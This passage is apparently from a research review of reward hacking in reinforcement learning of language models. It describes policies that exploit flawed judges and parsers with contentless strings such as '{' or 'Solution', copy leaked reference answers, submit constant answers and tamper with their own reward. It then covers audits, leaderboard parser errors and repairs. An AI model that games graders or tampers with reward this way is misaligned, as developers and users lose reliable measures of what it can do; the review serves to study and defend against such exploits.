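The Hacker received no reward for the behaviour in the second column, so something carried over in both directions, but it isn't clear what. Because the comparison is with the model before reinforcement learning, some of the rise might come from general damage to the model rather than a learned habit of exploitation. Training a policy for just as long on the same coding tasks, with a grader it couldn't exploit, would help to separate these explanations. The Hacker also had an explicit incentive to evade a detector, which ordinary training doesn't provide.

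The Auditor, which reads the reward model's internal activations to distinguish exploits from good responses, gives mixed evidence for a single habit. An Auditor trained on sycophancy could detect length exploits fairly well and vice versa, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77. Transfer to or from code gaming was much weaker (0.55 to 0.62), although code gaming produced the strongest spread in behaviour. The exploits therefore don't share one clear pattern in the reward model's activations, but they could still have a common cause inside the policy that these tests would miss.

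Other experiments suggest some carry-over between tasks. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study in which Denison and colleagues trained assistants in a series of environments, each open to more serious abuse than the last. Learning the early, mild exploits made later ones more likely, and some models tampered with their own reward without having trained on that task. Taylor and colleagues trained models on demonstrations of harmless exploits, and the models then used new exploits in new environments. In work by MacDiarmid and colleagues, models that had learned to cheat in coding environments later showed behaviour resembling sabotage.

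None of these experiments started with a master key, a contentless string such as "{" that earns reward. To tamper with tests, a policy must learn how the environment scores it, and that skill could be useful elsewhere. A policy can learn to write "{" without learning how it is scored, because those responses earned reward. It is an open question whether learning a master key makes a policy quicker to exploit a different grader, and testing this with small models would take little compute.

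### Where an exploit stops spreading

Even when the same judge grades every task, an exploit gains nothing on tasks where ordinary responses earn more, as on the easy problems of Lyu and colleagues. How poorly ordinary responses must score for an exploit to help depends on the kind of task. When General-Verifier is the judge, a blank response beats an ordinary attempt on MATH if the policy's acceptance rate there is below 67%, but on the multi-subject questions only if it is below 27%.

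Easy tasks can therefore protect hard ones to some extent. Suppose that all ten families in the illustration share the flawed grader, but the policy passes 80% of the tasks in some families and 20% in the others. The string's average advantage is −0.5 in an easy family. With five easy and five hard families, the average over all ten is +0.25, so the string still spreads, but its average advantage is a quarter of what it would be if all ten were hard. With seven easy families, the average is slightly negative. This protection, too, depends on the policy using the string everywhere. A policy that learns to write it only on hard questions avoids the penalty on easy ones.

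Rejecting an exploit becomes less effective once the policy uses it in most responses. If a policy writes "{" in 90% of its responses, and these are independent, about 43% of groups of eight will consist entirely of "{" responses. A sound grader rejects all eight, so the policy learns nothing from the group. An exploit that became dominant under a flawed judge could therefore persist for some time on tasks whose own graders never accept it.

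## Records from leaderboards and large training runs

Most experiments so far used small policies, and the researchers were usually looking for exploitation. Leaderboards and AI laboratories run the same kinds of graders on far more tasks, and some have published what went wrong.

### One parser and 3,751 leaderboard scores

The Open LLM Leaderboard was a public ranking of openly available models, run by the company Hugging Face. One of its tests, MATH-Hard, used 1,324 of the most difficult MATH problems. A single parser graded every model's answers, about five million responses for 3,751 models.

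The parser looked for the answer in a fixed sentence that began "Final answer is" and ended "I hope it is correct." Each prompt contained five solved examples that ended this way, but many models used other wording or put the answer in a box, so the parser found nothing. When it found an answer, it often couldn't read intervals, matrices or percentages. It reduced the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 to 0.

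In February 2025, Hugging Face replaced this parser with Math-Verify, a three-line code change, and re-scored every model. The average model gained 61 correct answers, or 4.66 percentage points. The largest average gains were in algebra (8.27 points) and prealgebra (6.93 points), where answers are often sets or matrices. A few models gained nearly 90 points in these subjects.

The gains also varied greatly between model families. Scores more than doubled for Qwen models and almost tripled for DeepSeek models, which usually box their answers. Nvidia's AceMath models moved to the top of the MATH-Hard ranking, followed by models derived from Qwen. In the overall ranking, which combines several tests, the top four places didn't change, but many models rose 200 places or more.

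The parser mainly penalised models that presented their answers differently, even though applying it to every model looks fair. Hugging Face discovered the problem because Qwen's scores were far below those its developers had reported. Without those figures, the error might have lasted longer. The new scores are probably still slightly low, since Math-Verify also rejects some correct answers.

### Three scorers on the same responses

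*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) reports an even larger discrepancy. The researchers had two Qwen3 models attempt the 500 problems in MATH-500, a standard subset of MATH, and two years of AIME problems. The models answered each problem eight times, and three scorers graded the same responses.

The strictest scorer, like the NVIDIA parser in the first section, looks only for "Answer:" and compares strings. Another version also accepts a boxed answer. The third scorer, Math-Verify, compares mathematical values.

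| Model and problems | "Answer:" only | "Answer:" or box | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 18.6% | 78.2% | 96.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 5.0% | 73.3% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 2.9% | 65.4% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | 35.1% | 71.7% | 94.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2024 | 2.1% | 76.7% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2025 | 2.9% | 68.8% | 70.4% |

The prompt asked for a last line beginning "Answer:", but Qwen3 had learned to box its answers in earlier training and often wrote only the box. The researchers estimate that the strictest scorer missed about 60% to 98% of responses. If Math-Verify graded the responses correctly, the strictest scorer's false negative rate was between 63% and 97%.

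Reading the boxed answer closes most of the gap. Comparing values instead of strings adds another 18 to 23 points on MATH-500, but only 1 to 3 points on AIME, where every answer is a whole number and notation rarely matters.

The researchers also found that a change of format can look like learning. They trained both models to reason more briefly by having them imitate their own responses to a prompt that asked for concise solutions. This objective requires no answer key, although the researchers filtered responses with an extended version of Math-Verify that reads both boxes and "Answer:" lines. The models started using simpler notation and writing "Answer:" lines without a box.

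On MATH-500, the 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 18.6% to 85.0% during training when measured with the strictest scorer, but fell from 96.4% to 93.0% with Math-Verify. Most of that fall was also a parsing error, because Math-Verify couldn't parse some plain-text answers. The extended version can parse them, and it gave a score 3.2 points higher, at about 96.2%, almost the same as before training.

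The errors on the leaderboard and in this comparison are measurement errors, not evidence of exploitation, because the parsers rejected correct answers and no policy was training against them. They do show that one extraction rule can change the verdict on most responses to most problems. If the strictest scorer had supplied the rewards, the 8-billion-parameter model could have gained almost 60 points on MATH-500 just by moving its answers from the box to an "Answer:" line. To a developer looking only at the reward, this would have looked like rapid progress in mathematics.

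### An audit of 147 environments

The company General Reasoning audited its graders while training a 120-billion-parameter model in 147 environments containing about 2.2 million tasks (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026, *Avalon-M1*). Up to nine copies of the model worked together on each task and shared the reward.

The team checked the logs of 10,000 to 100,000 sessions every one to three days. It looked for problems such as sessions with more than one final grade, or many sessions with exactly the same score. It also reconstructed the submitted work from the three best sessions in each environment and examined what that work did. Over the whole run, the team merged 305 fixes in 114 environment repositories. The table shows the categories most relevant to grading, which overlap because one environment can have several problems.

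| Problem | Environments with a fix |
|---|---|
| Feedback, metadata or error messages revealed the reference answer, the rubric or the hidden tests' names | 60 |
| The environment graded repeat submissions | 48 |
| Grading mistakes or broken tasks | 34 |
| A constant or trivial answer earned much of the score | 16 |
| A judge failed to grade properly | 11 |

Leaked references are the most common problem, but they differ from the grader errors in earlier sections. A policy that copies a leaked answer submits the right answer, so even a perfect parser would accept it. Rejecting the answer requires evidence of how the policy got it.

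Constant answers earn reward without any knowledge of the task. In a graphics environment, the expected output was a failure report for 93% of the visible test cases in one group. Programs that always reported a failure took the top three places, with scores of 0.71 to 0.76, and about 80% of each score came from this trick. The best legitimate program scored 0.37.

In another environment, a program that returned an error for every input got 75% of the best honest program's score, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly that score. In some of these sessions, the program may have been unfinished and always produced an error for that reason, but training would still reinforce it.

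The 11 judge failures were mostly breakdowns, such as timeouts, replies without a verdict, and submissions too long for the judge to read. Zarov and colleagues list them under health and grading, separately from reward hacks, so they don't add to the cases of judges accepting "Solution" or an opening bracket.

Judge failures can bias training. A developer can discard a session that crashes, but if the judge fails and the environment returns a zero, the policy trains on that zero as if its work had been wrong. Zarov and colleagues found that these false zeros tend to depend on the policy's behaviour. If a judge fails on long submissions, for example, training will discourage long submissions even when they are correct.

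General Reasoning had also audited the environments before training, but the team first noticed many of these kinds of problem in the policy's own sessions. When the team closed one route, the policy sometimes found another, as also happened when Lyu and colleagues blocked single patterns. After the team removed later fixes from the version history of a set of coding tasks, the policy downloaded published code or fixes instead in 24 of the 66 sessions in one audit. Those sessions averaged a score of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest.

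The number of fixes doesn't measure how much damage the flaws did. An environment counts towards the 60 even if no session used the leaked answer, and one with a single fix may have given thousands of false rewards. The team repaired flaws during training and had no parallel run that left them in place, so the audit can't show how different the final model would have been without the repairs, or how much it had already learned from the flaws.

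### Judges and parsers at other laboratories

*Gaia2* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for AI agents, reports a clear case of a policy exploiting a judge. The researchers also used the benchmark's grader, which includes a judge, to compute rewards. On search tasks, the policy learned to fill its outputs with increasingly complex code-like text, which led the judge to accept wrong results. This text resembles the gibberish that fooled the judge in the experiments by Huang and colleagues. In later runs, the researchers stopped the exploit by adding a check on output style that was the same for all tasks.

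In *Maco-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model on several kinds of work, including office tasks for which a 397-billion-parameter judge supplied part of the reward. The judge did not penalise invalid tool calls enough, which contributed to repeated collapses in the reward. This differs from reward exploitation, in which reward goes up. A plausible explanation is that invalid calls spread while the judge tolerated them, until the policy could no longer complete the tasks.

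The team then tightened the checks on whether actions had been carried out, shortened the attempts, and ended any attempt that made an invalid call, giving it a reward of zero. Training was stable for the next 100 steps. Because the team made these changes together, the result doesn't show how much of the problem came from the judge.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much reward an exploit captured, which few others have done. In an early run, 12.33% of all attempts in one coding environment used reference code that had been left exposed. These attempts made up 42.84% of those that earned any reward. Although the policy exploited a leak rather than a grading error, the figures show that an exploit's share of all attempts can understate its effect on training.

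The company Reflection trained its Beam model on more than 100 million attempts over four weeks. According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the team began with a mathematics parser based on Math-Verify. The parser rejected correct answers in unfamiliar notation, such as "sqrt(13)" instead of the LaTeX form. It also accepted some wrong answers because it converted them into the wrong kind of mathematical object. Reflection fixed both problems and describes them as flaws that the team noticed, not as exploits that the policy learned. The false positives are still a reason not to rely too heavily on the clean run with Math-Verify by Huang and colleagues.

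Reflection found that language-model judges graded science questions inconsistently. If the reference answer was 3.5 m/s, for instance, a judge might accept 3.51 m/s one time and reject it the next. The team rewrote the questions to specify the units, the precision and any physical constants, and removed those that a judge still couldn't grade reliably.

The team also removed questions with very common answers, such as 0, 1 and π, because a policy could often earn the reward by guessing. It limited most answers to 200 characters to prevent hedging, such as listing several possible answers. That limit would also block long gibberish, but not a short master key.

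Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes using a single model to grade the open-ended criteria for general professional work across thousands of environments, so a flaw in that judge could affect very many tasks. Before training, Xiaomi compared the verdicts of several judges and tested the grading with solutions that looked correct but didn't solve the task. The exploits that the paper describes in detail involve coding agents looking up existing solutions and do not involve the judge.

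Xiaomi kept the share of confirmed hacks below 2% throughout training. The model that confirmed them looked for coding solutions that depended on outside or leaked answers, so the figure is weak evidence about whether any response fooled the judge for professional work. Each training step used about 25,000 attempts, so 2% would be about 500 per step if the share refers to all of them. Confirmed hacks earned no reward, but undetected ones could have.

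A judge's preferences can also be exploited without reinforcement learning. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that automatically revised another model's prompt to raise its scores from a judge. The judge gave higher scores to explanations with certain technical keywords, so the system changed the prompt to make every explanation begin with a standard passage full of them. The scores rose although the passage added nothing of substance.

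These reports come from real training at a scale that few academic experiments can match, but the laboratories chose what to publish. A laboratory that reports no judge exploits may have had none, failed to detect them, or left them out. One that lists many fixes may only have searched thoroughly, so the number of reported exploits or fixes is a poor basis for comparing laboratories.

Outside checks can also differ from a developer's own account. Xiaomi reports that it had an agent search its environments for exploits and repaired the environments until the agent could find no more. Zarov and colleagues examined an open MiMo coding environment and found that 519 of its 2,698 tasks still contained the reference solution. Xiaomi may have trained on a different or cleaner version, so the two accounts don't necessarily conflict. But a developer who downloaded the open version would have needed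 to fix those tasks.

### One shared bug or many similar ones

If an audit finds the same problem in dozens of environments, they may share faulty code, or their developers may have made similar mistakes separately. The old leaderboard parser was a single piece of code, so replacing it changed the scores of thousands of models at once. General Reasoning likewise dealt with repeat submissions through one change to its shared software kit, which stops an environment from grading a session again after its final submission. Forty-eight environments got the change by switching to the new release.

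The 16 environments with constant-answer problems appear to contain separate mistakes. The trivial answer that earned reward was a failure message in one environment, the average value in others, and a copy of the input in another. A policy that learned to report failure in the graphics environment would gain nothing by doing so in a task that rewards the average value. It could still learn a general habit of trying trivial answers, which might earn it reward in several of these environments.

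Leaked reference answers are harder to classify. Some environments revealed the answer in their feedback, and others in metadata or error messages. Some of these leaks may have been caused by how tools returned their results, but the published counts don't separate them. A policy that learned to search everything it received for the answer could exploit many of the leaks, even if each needed its own fix.

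The number of affected environments therefore isn't enough to estimate the risk. If larger policies behave like the tiny model that Li and colleagues trained, one exploit that works in 16 environments is more dangerous than 16 exploits that each work in one, although an audit would count 16 affected environments in both cases. Auditors could distinguish the two by testing whether the kind of response that exploited one environment also works in the others.

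NVIDIA adapted a parser from verl's, so a repair to verl's parser doesn't automatically reach NVIDIA's copy. A policy may be able to use the same exploit in both, and developers have to repair each one separately.

Flaws in public environments spread between laboratories in the same way. Zarov and colleagues found that SWE-Gym, a public collection of coding tasks, exposed later fixes through its version history, and they repaired the version they used. Reflection used SWE-Gym to help assemble tasks for Beam and separately removed later history from its own copies of the repositories. Anyone who starts from the original collection has to find and fix the same leak.

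## Tests of repairs

A developer who finds a flaw in a grader can retrain the judge, change how its verdicts become rewards, or add a second grader. Researchers have tested some of these repairs only on fixed sets of responses, and others by training a policy against the repaired grader. Training is the harder test because it reinforces whatever the grader still accepts, including responses that nobody thought to put in the fixed set.

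### Teaching a judge to reject empty responses

Zhao and colleagues trained a judge called Master-RM to resist master keys. They started with the 160,000 graded responses used to train Multi-sub RM. For 20,000 of these examples, they had GPT-4o-mini write a new solution, then added only its first sentence to the data, labelled as wrong. In one such sentence, the solver says only that they must find two sets and then their intersection. None of the added examples overlapped with the ten master keys in the test. The team then fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, on all 180,000 examples.

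On the multi-subject questions, neither judge accepted any key more than 0.2% of the time. The open-ended questions in NaturalReasoning were harder. The table shows how often each judge accepted each of six keys on these questions.

| String | Multi-sub RM | Master-RM 7B | Master-RM 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank space | 11.5% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| Full stop | 1.2% | 0.0% | 5.0% |
| Comma | 1.9% | 0.8% | 5.1% |
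| Colon | 11.0% | 2.9% | 4.2% |
| "Thought process:" | 10.9% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| "Let's solve this problem step by step." | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Multi-sub RM is a good control because it is the same 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned without the added examples. Over all five test sets, it accepted master keys 1.1% of the time, against 12.6% for the model it was built from. Ordinary training in grading therefore accounted for most of the reduction, and the added examples removed most of the remaining false acceptances. The added examples were full sentences, yet the smaller judge also learned to reject blanks and symbols. The larger judge accepted the full stop and the comma more often than Multi-sub RM did, so adding the examples doesn't help with every string.

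The added examples did not make the smaller judge too strict. On ordinary responses, it agreed with GPT-4o (Cohen's kappa of 0.91) and with human markers (0.90) about as well as the best judges in the study did.

All of these tests used fixed responses, and the ten keys, like the added examples, are short and have almost no content. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, tested Master-RM on a broader collection of strings unlike its training data. It accepted at least one of them on about 2% to 10% of questions. Even a 10% acceptance rate may be too low to exploit on most tasks. If a judge accepts 20% of ordinary attempts, a policy gets less reward from a string accepted 10% of the time than from trying to solve the problem. The string could still increase reward on tasks that the policy almost never solves.

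Retraining the judge has also worked in a test with a live policy. In the same work, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the judge, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, to reject a wide range of worthless responses. They then repeated their ten-seed experiment described earlier, in which half of the runs on MATH had collapsed. This time none of the ten did, and on GSM8K the number of collapses fell from three in ten to none. Ten runs without a collapse are still consistent with a true collapse rate of up to about 26%, but they are much stronger evidence than a single healthy run.

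### Judges that output only a verdict

Huang and colleagues recommend discriminative judges such as xVerify, which had done well in their static test. They also trained a policy against xVerify-3B on the DeepScaleR questions. The gap between the training reward and GPT-4o's verdicts never exceeded 0.004 and did not grow. The policy scored 21.7% on AIME 2024 near the end of training, compared with 20.4% for the best checkpoint trained with the original, unexploited judge. The difference is less than half a problem on a test of 30.

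That result comes from one run, but Lyu and colleagues ran six more with the smaller xVerify-0.5B. Three of these used the hard problems and the same seeded policies that had exploited other judges. None showed exploitation, as expected from the judge's low exposure. xVerify-0.5B accepted no string on more than 0.4% of problems, so a string in 4% of responses would earn about 0.04 rewards per step, far below 1.92, the lowest exposure at which any pattern had taken hold.

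The short output probably doesn't protect these judges. The Qwen3 judge that Li and colleagues started with also answered yes or no immediately, and policies exploited it in eight of 20 runs. Fine-tuning fixed the problem without changing the output format. There is better evidence for training a judge to compare answers, with worthless responses among the examples if necessary, than for removing its reasoning.

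A verifier that resists empty strings doesn't necessarily grade well either. Of the difficult correct answers that Math-Verify had rejected, xVerify-0.5B accepted 62% and xVerify-3B 78%, while General-Verifier, which is far easier to fool, accepted 86%. Both xVerify models also need a reference answer, so they can't replace a judge on tasks without one.

### The price of strict parsers

A stricter answer parser avoids the weaknesses of judges but lets fewer answer formats earn a reward. In Ray's test of existing software, a checker stricter than Math-Verify accepted none of the wrong responses but could parse fewer responses overall.

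The stricter checker rejected no correct answers, because all 24 responses it couldn't parse were wrong. But Ray generated the responses from templates, and a real policy would also write some correct answers in formats the checker couldn't parse. Ray therefore recommends reporting a checker's false positive rate together with how many responses it accepts and how many it can parse.

How much a strict grading rule harms training depends on whether the policy can adapt to it. Egashira and colleagues' policies soon stopped using a format that the grader rejected, and they mostly learned arithmetic as well as before. A rule that demands a marked final answer should do similarly little harm. A policy can't adapt so easily when the rules can't compare the correct answer, such as a phrase or a formula with several equivalent versions. Such answers were common in general science, where adding a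 judge after Math-Verify improved the policy's best score.

### Hiding part of the rubric at each step

Rubrics are another target for repair because the same criteria often recur across tasks. A criterion such as "well-organized" may appear on thousands of questions, and a policy can satisfy it on all of them by opening each answer with a list. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested leaving a random part of each rubric out of the reward at every training step. All responses to the same question are scored on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them.

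The team trained Qwen3 policies on medical and scientific questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded each policy's answers to a separate set of questions. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter policy's medical score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. Late in training, its answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists.

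The table gives the gold judge's average score over steps 400 to 600.

| Policy | Questions | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Medical | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| 8B | Science | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| 4B | Medical | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| 4B | Science | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
| 1.7B | Medical | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| 1.7B | Science | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |

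At least one of the two dropout rates helped in every row, by up to 7 points. Each setting was run only once, so the smallest differences could be noise. Dropping about 60% of the criteria lowered the 8-billion-parameter policy's medical score by half a point.

The method makes the reward for narrow tricks less reliable without changing which responses earn more on average. Suppose one response beats its group by 10 points on a single criterion, and another beats it by one point on each of ten criteria. If each criterion has an even chance of being dropped, both keep an average lead of 5 points, but the standard deviation of that lead is 5 points for the first response and 1.6 for the second. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

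Near-duplicate criteria weaken the effect, because if three criteria reward the same feature, dropping each with probability one half removes all three only one time in eight. The team's variant, Block Dropout, groups similar criteria and drops them together. It improved the gold score further for both subjects and all three model sizes.

Dropout slows exploitation but does not stop it. On science questions, the 8-billion-parameter policy's gold score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half of the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. The peak without dropout was 67.5%, well above either late average with dropout. A developer who can run regular checks with a gold judge would therefore gain more by keeping the best checkpoint than by using dropout. Dropout also would not help against a master key that makes the judge accept every criterion, because the response would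 get full marks on whichever criteria remained.

### Rewards that express doubt

A judge that outputs only 0 or 1 gives the same reward to a response it narrowly accepts as to one it accepts with high confidence. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, used a probability as the reward instead. Their 27-billion-parameter judge takes a problem and a response, without a reference answer, and estimates the probability that the final answer is correct. The researchers average this estimate over both orders of the options "correct" and "incorrect", then adjust it with two parameters fitted to 1,024 labelled responses from other models. If the estimates are well calibrated, about 80% of the responses that receive 0.8 are correct.

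The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on MATH problems for 100 steps and changed only the reward. The ordinary judge in the table uses the same underlying model, prompt and adjustment as the researchers' judge, but lacks its extra training.

| Reward | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

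The calibrated judge matched the answer key without access to it. Its average calibration error on the policy's responses was 0.074, about half the ordinary judge's 0.141. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout the run, with no sign of exploitation.

These results do not show that calibration prevented exploitation, because the ordinary judge was not exploited either. It also undervalued the policy's answers throughout. The 1.3-point difference in final accuracy is within the noise. Both judges were much larger than the policy, and the run produced only 25,600 responses.

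In a second experiment, which left more room for exploitation, Agnihotri and Kapoor trained for 50 steps on 1,758 problems that the policy mostly failed. Accuracy on MATH-500 reached 74.1%, compared with 75.3% when training used the answer key. The judge became overconfident, with an average estimate of 0.28 when only 17% of answers were correct, but the share of wrong answers it judged correct stayed at 9% to 10%. Over a similar number of responses in Wang's experiments, policies exploited judges that had no reference answers, including one that ranked answers about as well as this judge. The comparison is encouraging for the calibrated judge, but the two studies used different policies, problems and acceptance thresholds. Agnihotri and Kapoor also built the judge themselves and ran each setting once.

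Developers can also leave the grader alone and restrain the policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes runs on GSM8K with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge. Without restraint, the policy soon learned to exploit the judge with extra brackets and HTML tags. A penalty for drifting from the original model curbed this, as did a penalty on large gradients. The gradient penalty favours policies whose reward changes little when the policy changes slightly, and it gave the better final accuracy. A small drift penalty did not prevent the collapse that Zhao and colleagues reported, so the strength of the penalty probably matters.

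### Why a panel of judges adds less than it seems to

If one judge has a flaw, a developer might add judges from other companies and hope that they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine judges from seven model families. The judges decided whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 examples that 100 people had each labelled. Kohli measured the correlation between the judges' errors, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 means that the judges always fail together. The average was 0.39. The number of independent judges that would carry the same information is

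k / (1 + (k − 1) × correlation)

where k is the number of judges. For nine judges this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the examples, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel's majority vote was 72.0% accurate and the best single judge 71.8%.

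Newer and more accurate judges share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

Choosing judges from different model families helps only sometimes. Among the frontier judges that Hossain and colleagues tested, errors were about as correlated between companies (0.42) as between Google's own Gemini models (0.40). *SynthAVE* (2026), which describes a system for labelling products in online shops, found a larger difference, 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Its 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel still outperformed each individual judge. Mixing strong and weak models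 looked more promising, because the errors of frontier models and smaller open models had a correlation of only 0.07.

A small calculation shows what these correlations could mean for rewards. Suppose that two judges each accept 10% of wrong answers and reject 10% of correct ones, and that a response earns a reward only if both accept it. With an error rate of p for each judge, the chance that both err on the same response is

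p² + correlation × p(1 − p)

| Correlation of errors | Wrong answers that earn a reward | Correct answers that lose it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 19.0% |
| 0.07 | 1.6% | 18.4% |
| 0.56 | 6.0% | 14.0% |

At a correlation of 0.56, the second judge removes less than half of the false positives instead of nine tenths of them.

Training can make this worse, because the policy drifts towards responses that all the judges accept, even if they were rare at first. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3-70B each accept "Solution" on almost 90% of MATH questions, so both must accept it on at least about three quarters of them. Requiring General-Verifier to agree as well would block that string but would often let "Thought process:" through. Developers should therefore choose judges by comparing which strings each accepts.

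### Checks before training

Scoring trivial responses is the check that needs the least compute. A developer submits blanks, single symbols, opening phrases and constant answers such as 0 to a few hundred questions of each kind, using the prompt and extraction code from training. Lyu and colleagues tested 14 strings on 471 problems, which takes 6,594 verdicts per judge, fewer than the 8,192 responses in one training step of the runs by Huang and colleagues. Gupta and Joshi report that empty outputs made up 88% of the false positives in the ten-seed experiment, so this check covers the most common exploit in those runs.

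The developer should then compare each string's acceptance rate with that of the policy's ordinary attempts on the same tasks. A constant answer such as 0 is sometimes correct, so the developer should interpret its acceptance rate slightly differently, as a measure of how much reward the policy could earn by guessing.

An exposure audit also measures how often the policy writes strings that the judge might wrongly reward. It requires little sampling, since the 4,000 responses that Lyu and colleagues sampled from each starting policy were only about 5% of the number in one of their runs. The results support their decision not to train against Qwen3.8-27B. That judge accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of problems, and no policy wrote the string in more than 4.4% of responses, so it could earn at most 0.17 rewards per step. With 8,192 responses per step instead of 256, the same rates would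 raise that maximum to about 5.4. Each reward probably counts for less in a larger batch, but a judge that passes the audit for a small run still needs a new assessment for a large one.

Both checks cover only patterns that someone has listed. Fuzzing a parser with awkward inputs can extend the list, but none of these methods measures how often a policy will write convincing wrong solutions.

### Comparing the reward with a held-out grader

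Rewards alone can't show whether a policy is improving during training. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) demonstrates this by pairing the same policy and grader with three different rules for which responses are correct. The rewards are identical in all three cases, but the share of correct responses changes differently in each. Developers therefore need a second grader that isn't used to compute the reward.

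A sample is usually enough, as it was for Huang and colleagues. A pattern that had spread to 1% of responses would appear about ten times in their sample of 1,000. Reading the responses on which the graders disagree would then show what the policy had learned. Some tasks allow a complete check. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained policies against deliberately weakened graders while an exact checker scored every response, which showed the gap between reward and correctness at each step.

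Where no exact checker exists, the held-out grader will have its own biases. Yang and colleagues therefore look at how the two scores move rather than the gap between them. A constant bias toward generosity shifts a judge's whole curve, but it can't make one score fall while the other rises. The comparison can still miss exploitation if both graders accept the same new pattern. Frontier judges' errors correlate strongly, so adding a parser or a sample of human marks would be useful.

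### Why blocking one string may promote the next

The obvious repair, a rule that rejects a known exploit, can leave others available. When Lyu and colleagues blocked a policy's preferred string in two of their runs, another string replaced it after a delay of only 10 or 20 steps.

Blocking one exploit can cause training to reinforce another, because GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. Suppose a judge accepts string A on 70% of questions, string B on 50% and ordinary attempts on 20%, and the policy writes A more often than B. A spreads first. Once it fills most of each group, the average acceptance rate approaches 70%, so B scores below average and becomes rarer. If the judge is then changed to reject A, the average returns to about 20%. B now scores well above average, so training reinforces it.

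The length of the delay depends on the next string's exposure. On the curve that Lyu and colleagues fitted, onset comes around step 82 for a string with an exposure of 3.3 and around step 91 for one with an exposure of 3.0, so blocking the first would delay onset by about nine steps. If the next string had an exposure of 0.5, onset would move to about step 570, beyond the end of a 300-step run.

A rule that rejects a whole class of responses is more useful than a longer blocklist. Requiring a final answer before a response reaches the judge removes responses that contain only blanks, symbols or opening phrases. Retraining the judge on varied worthless responses may also protect against strings that nobody has listed. Either change alters which pattern has the highest exposure, so the developer has to repeat the audit.
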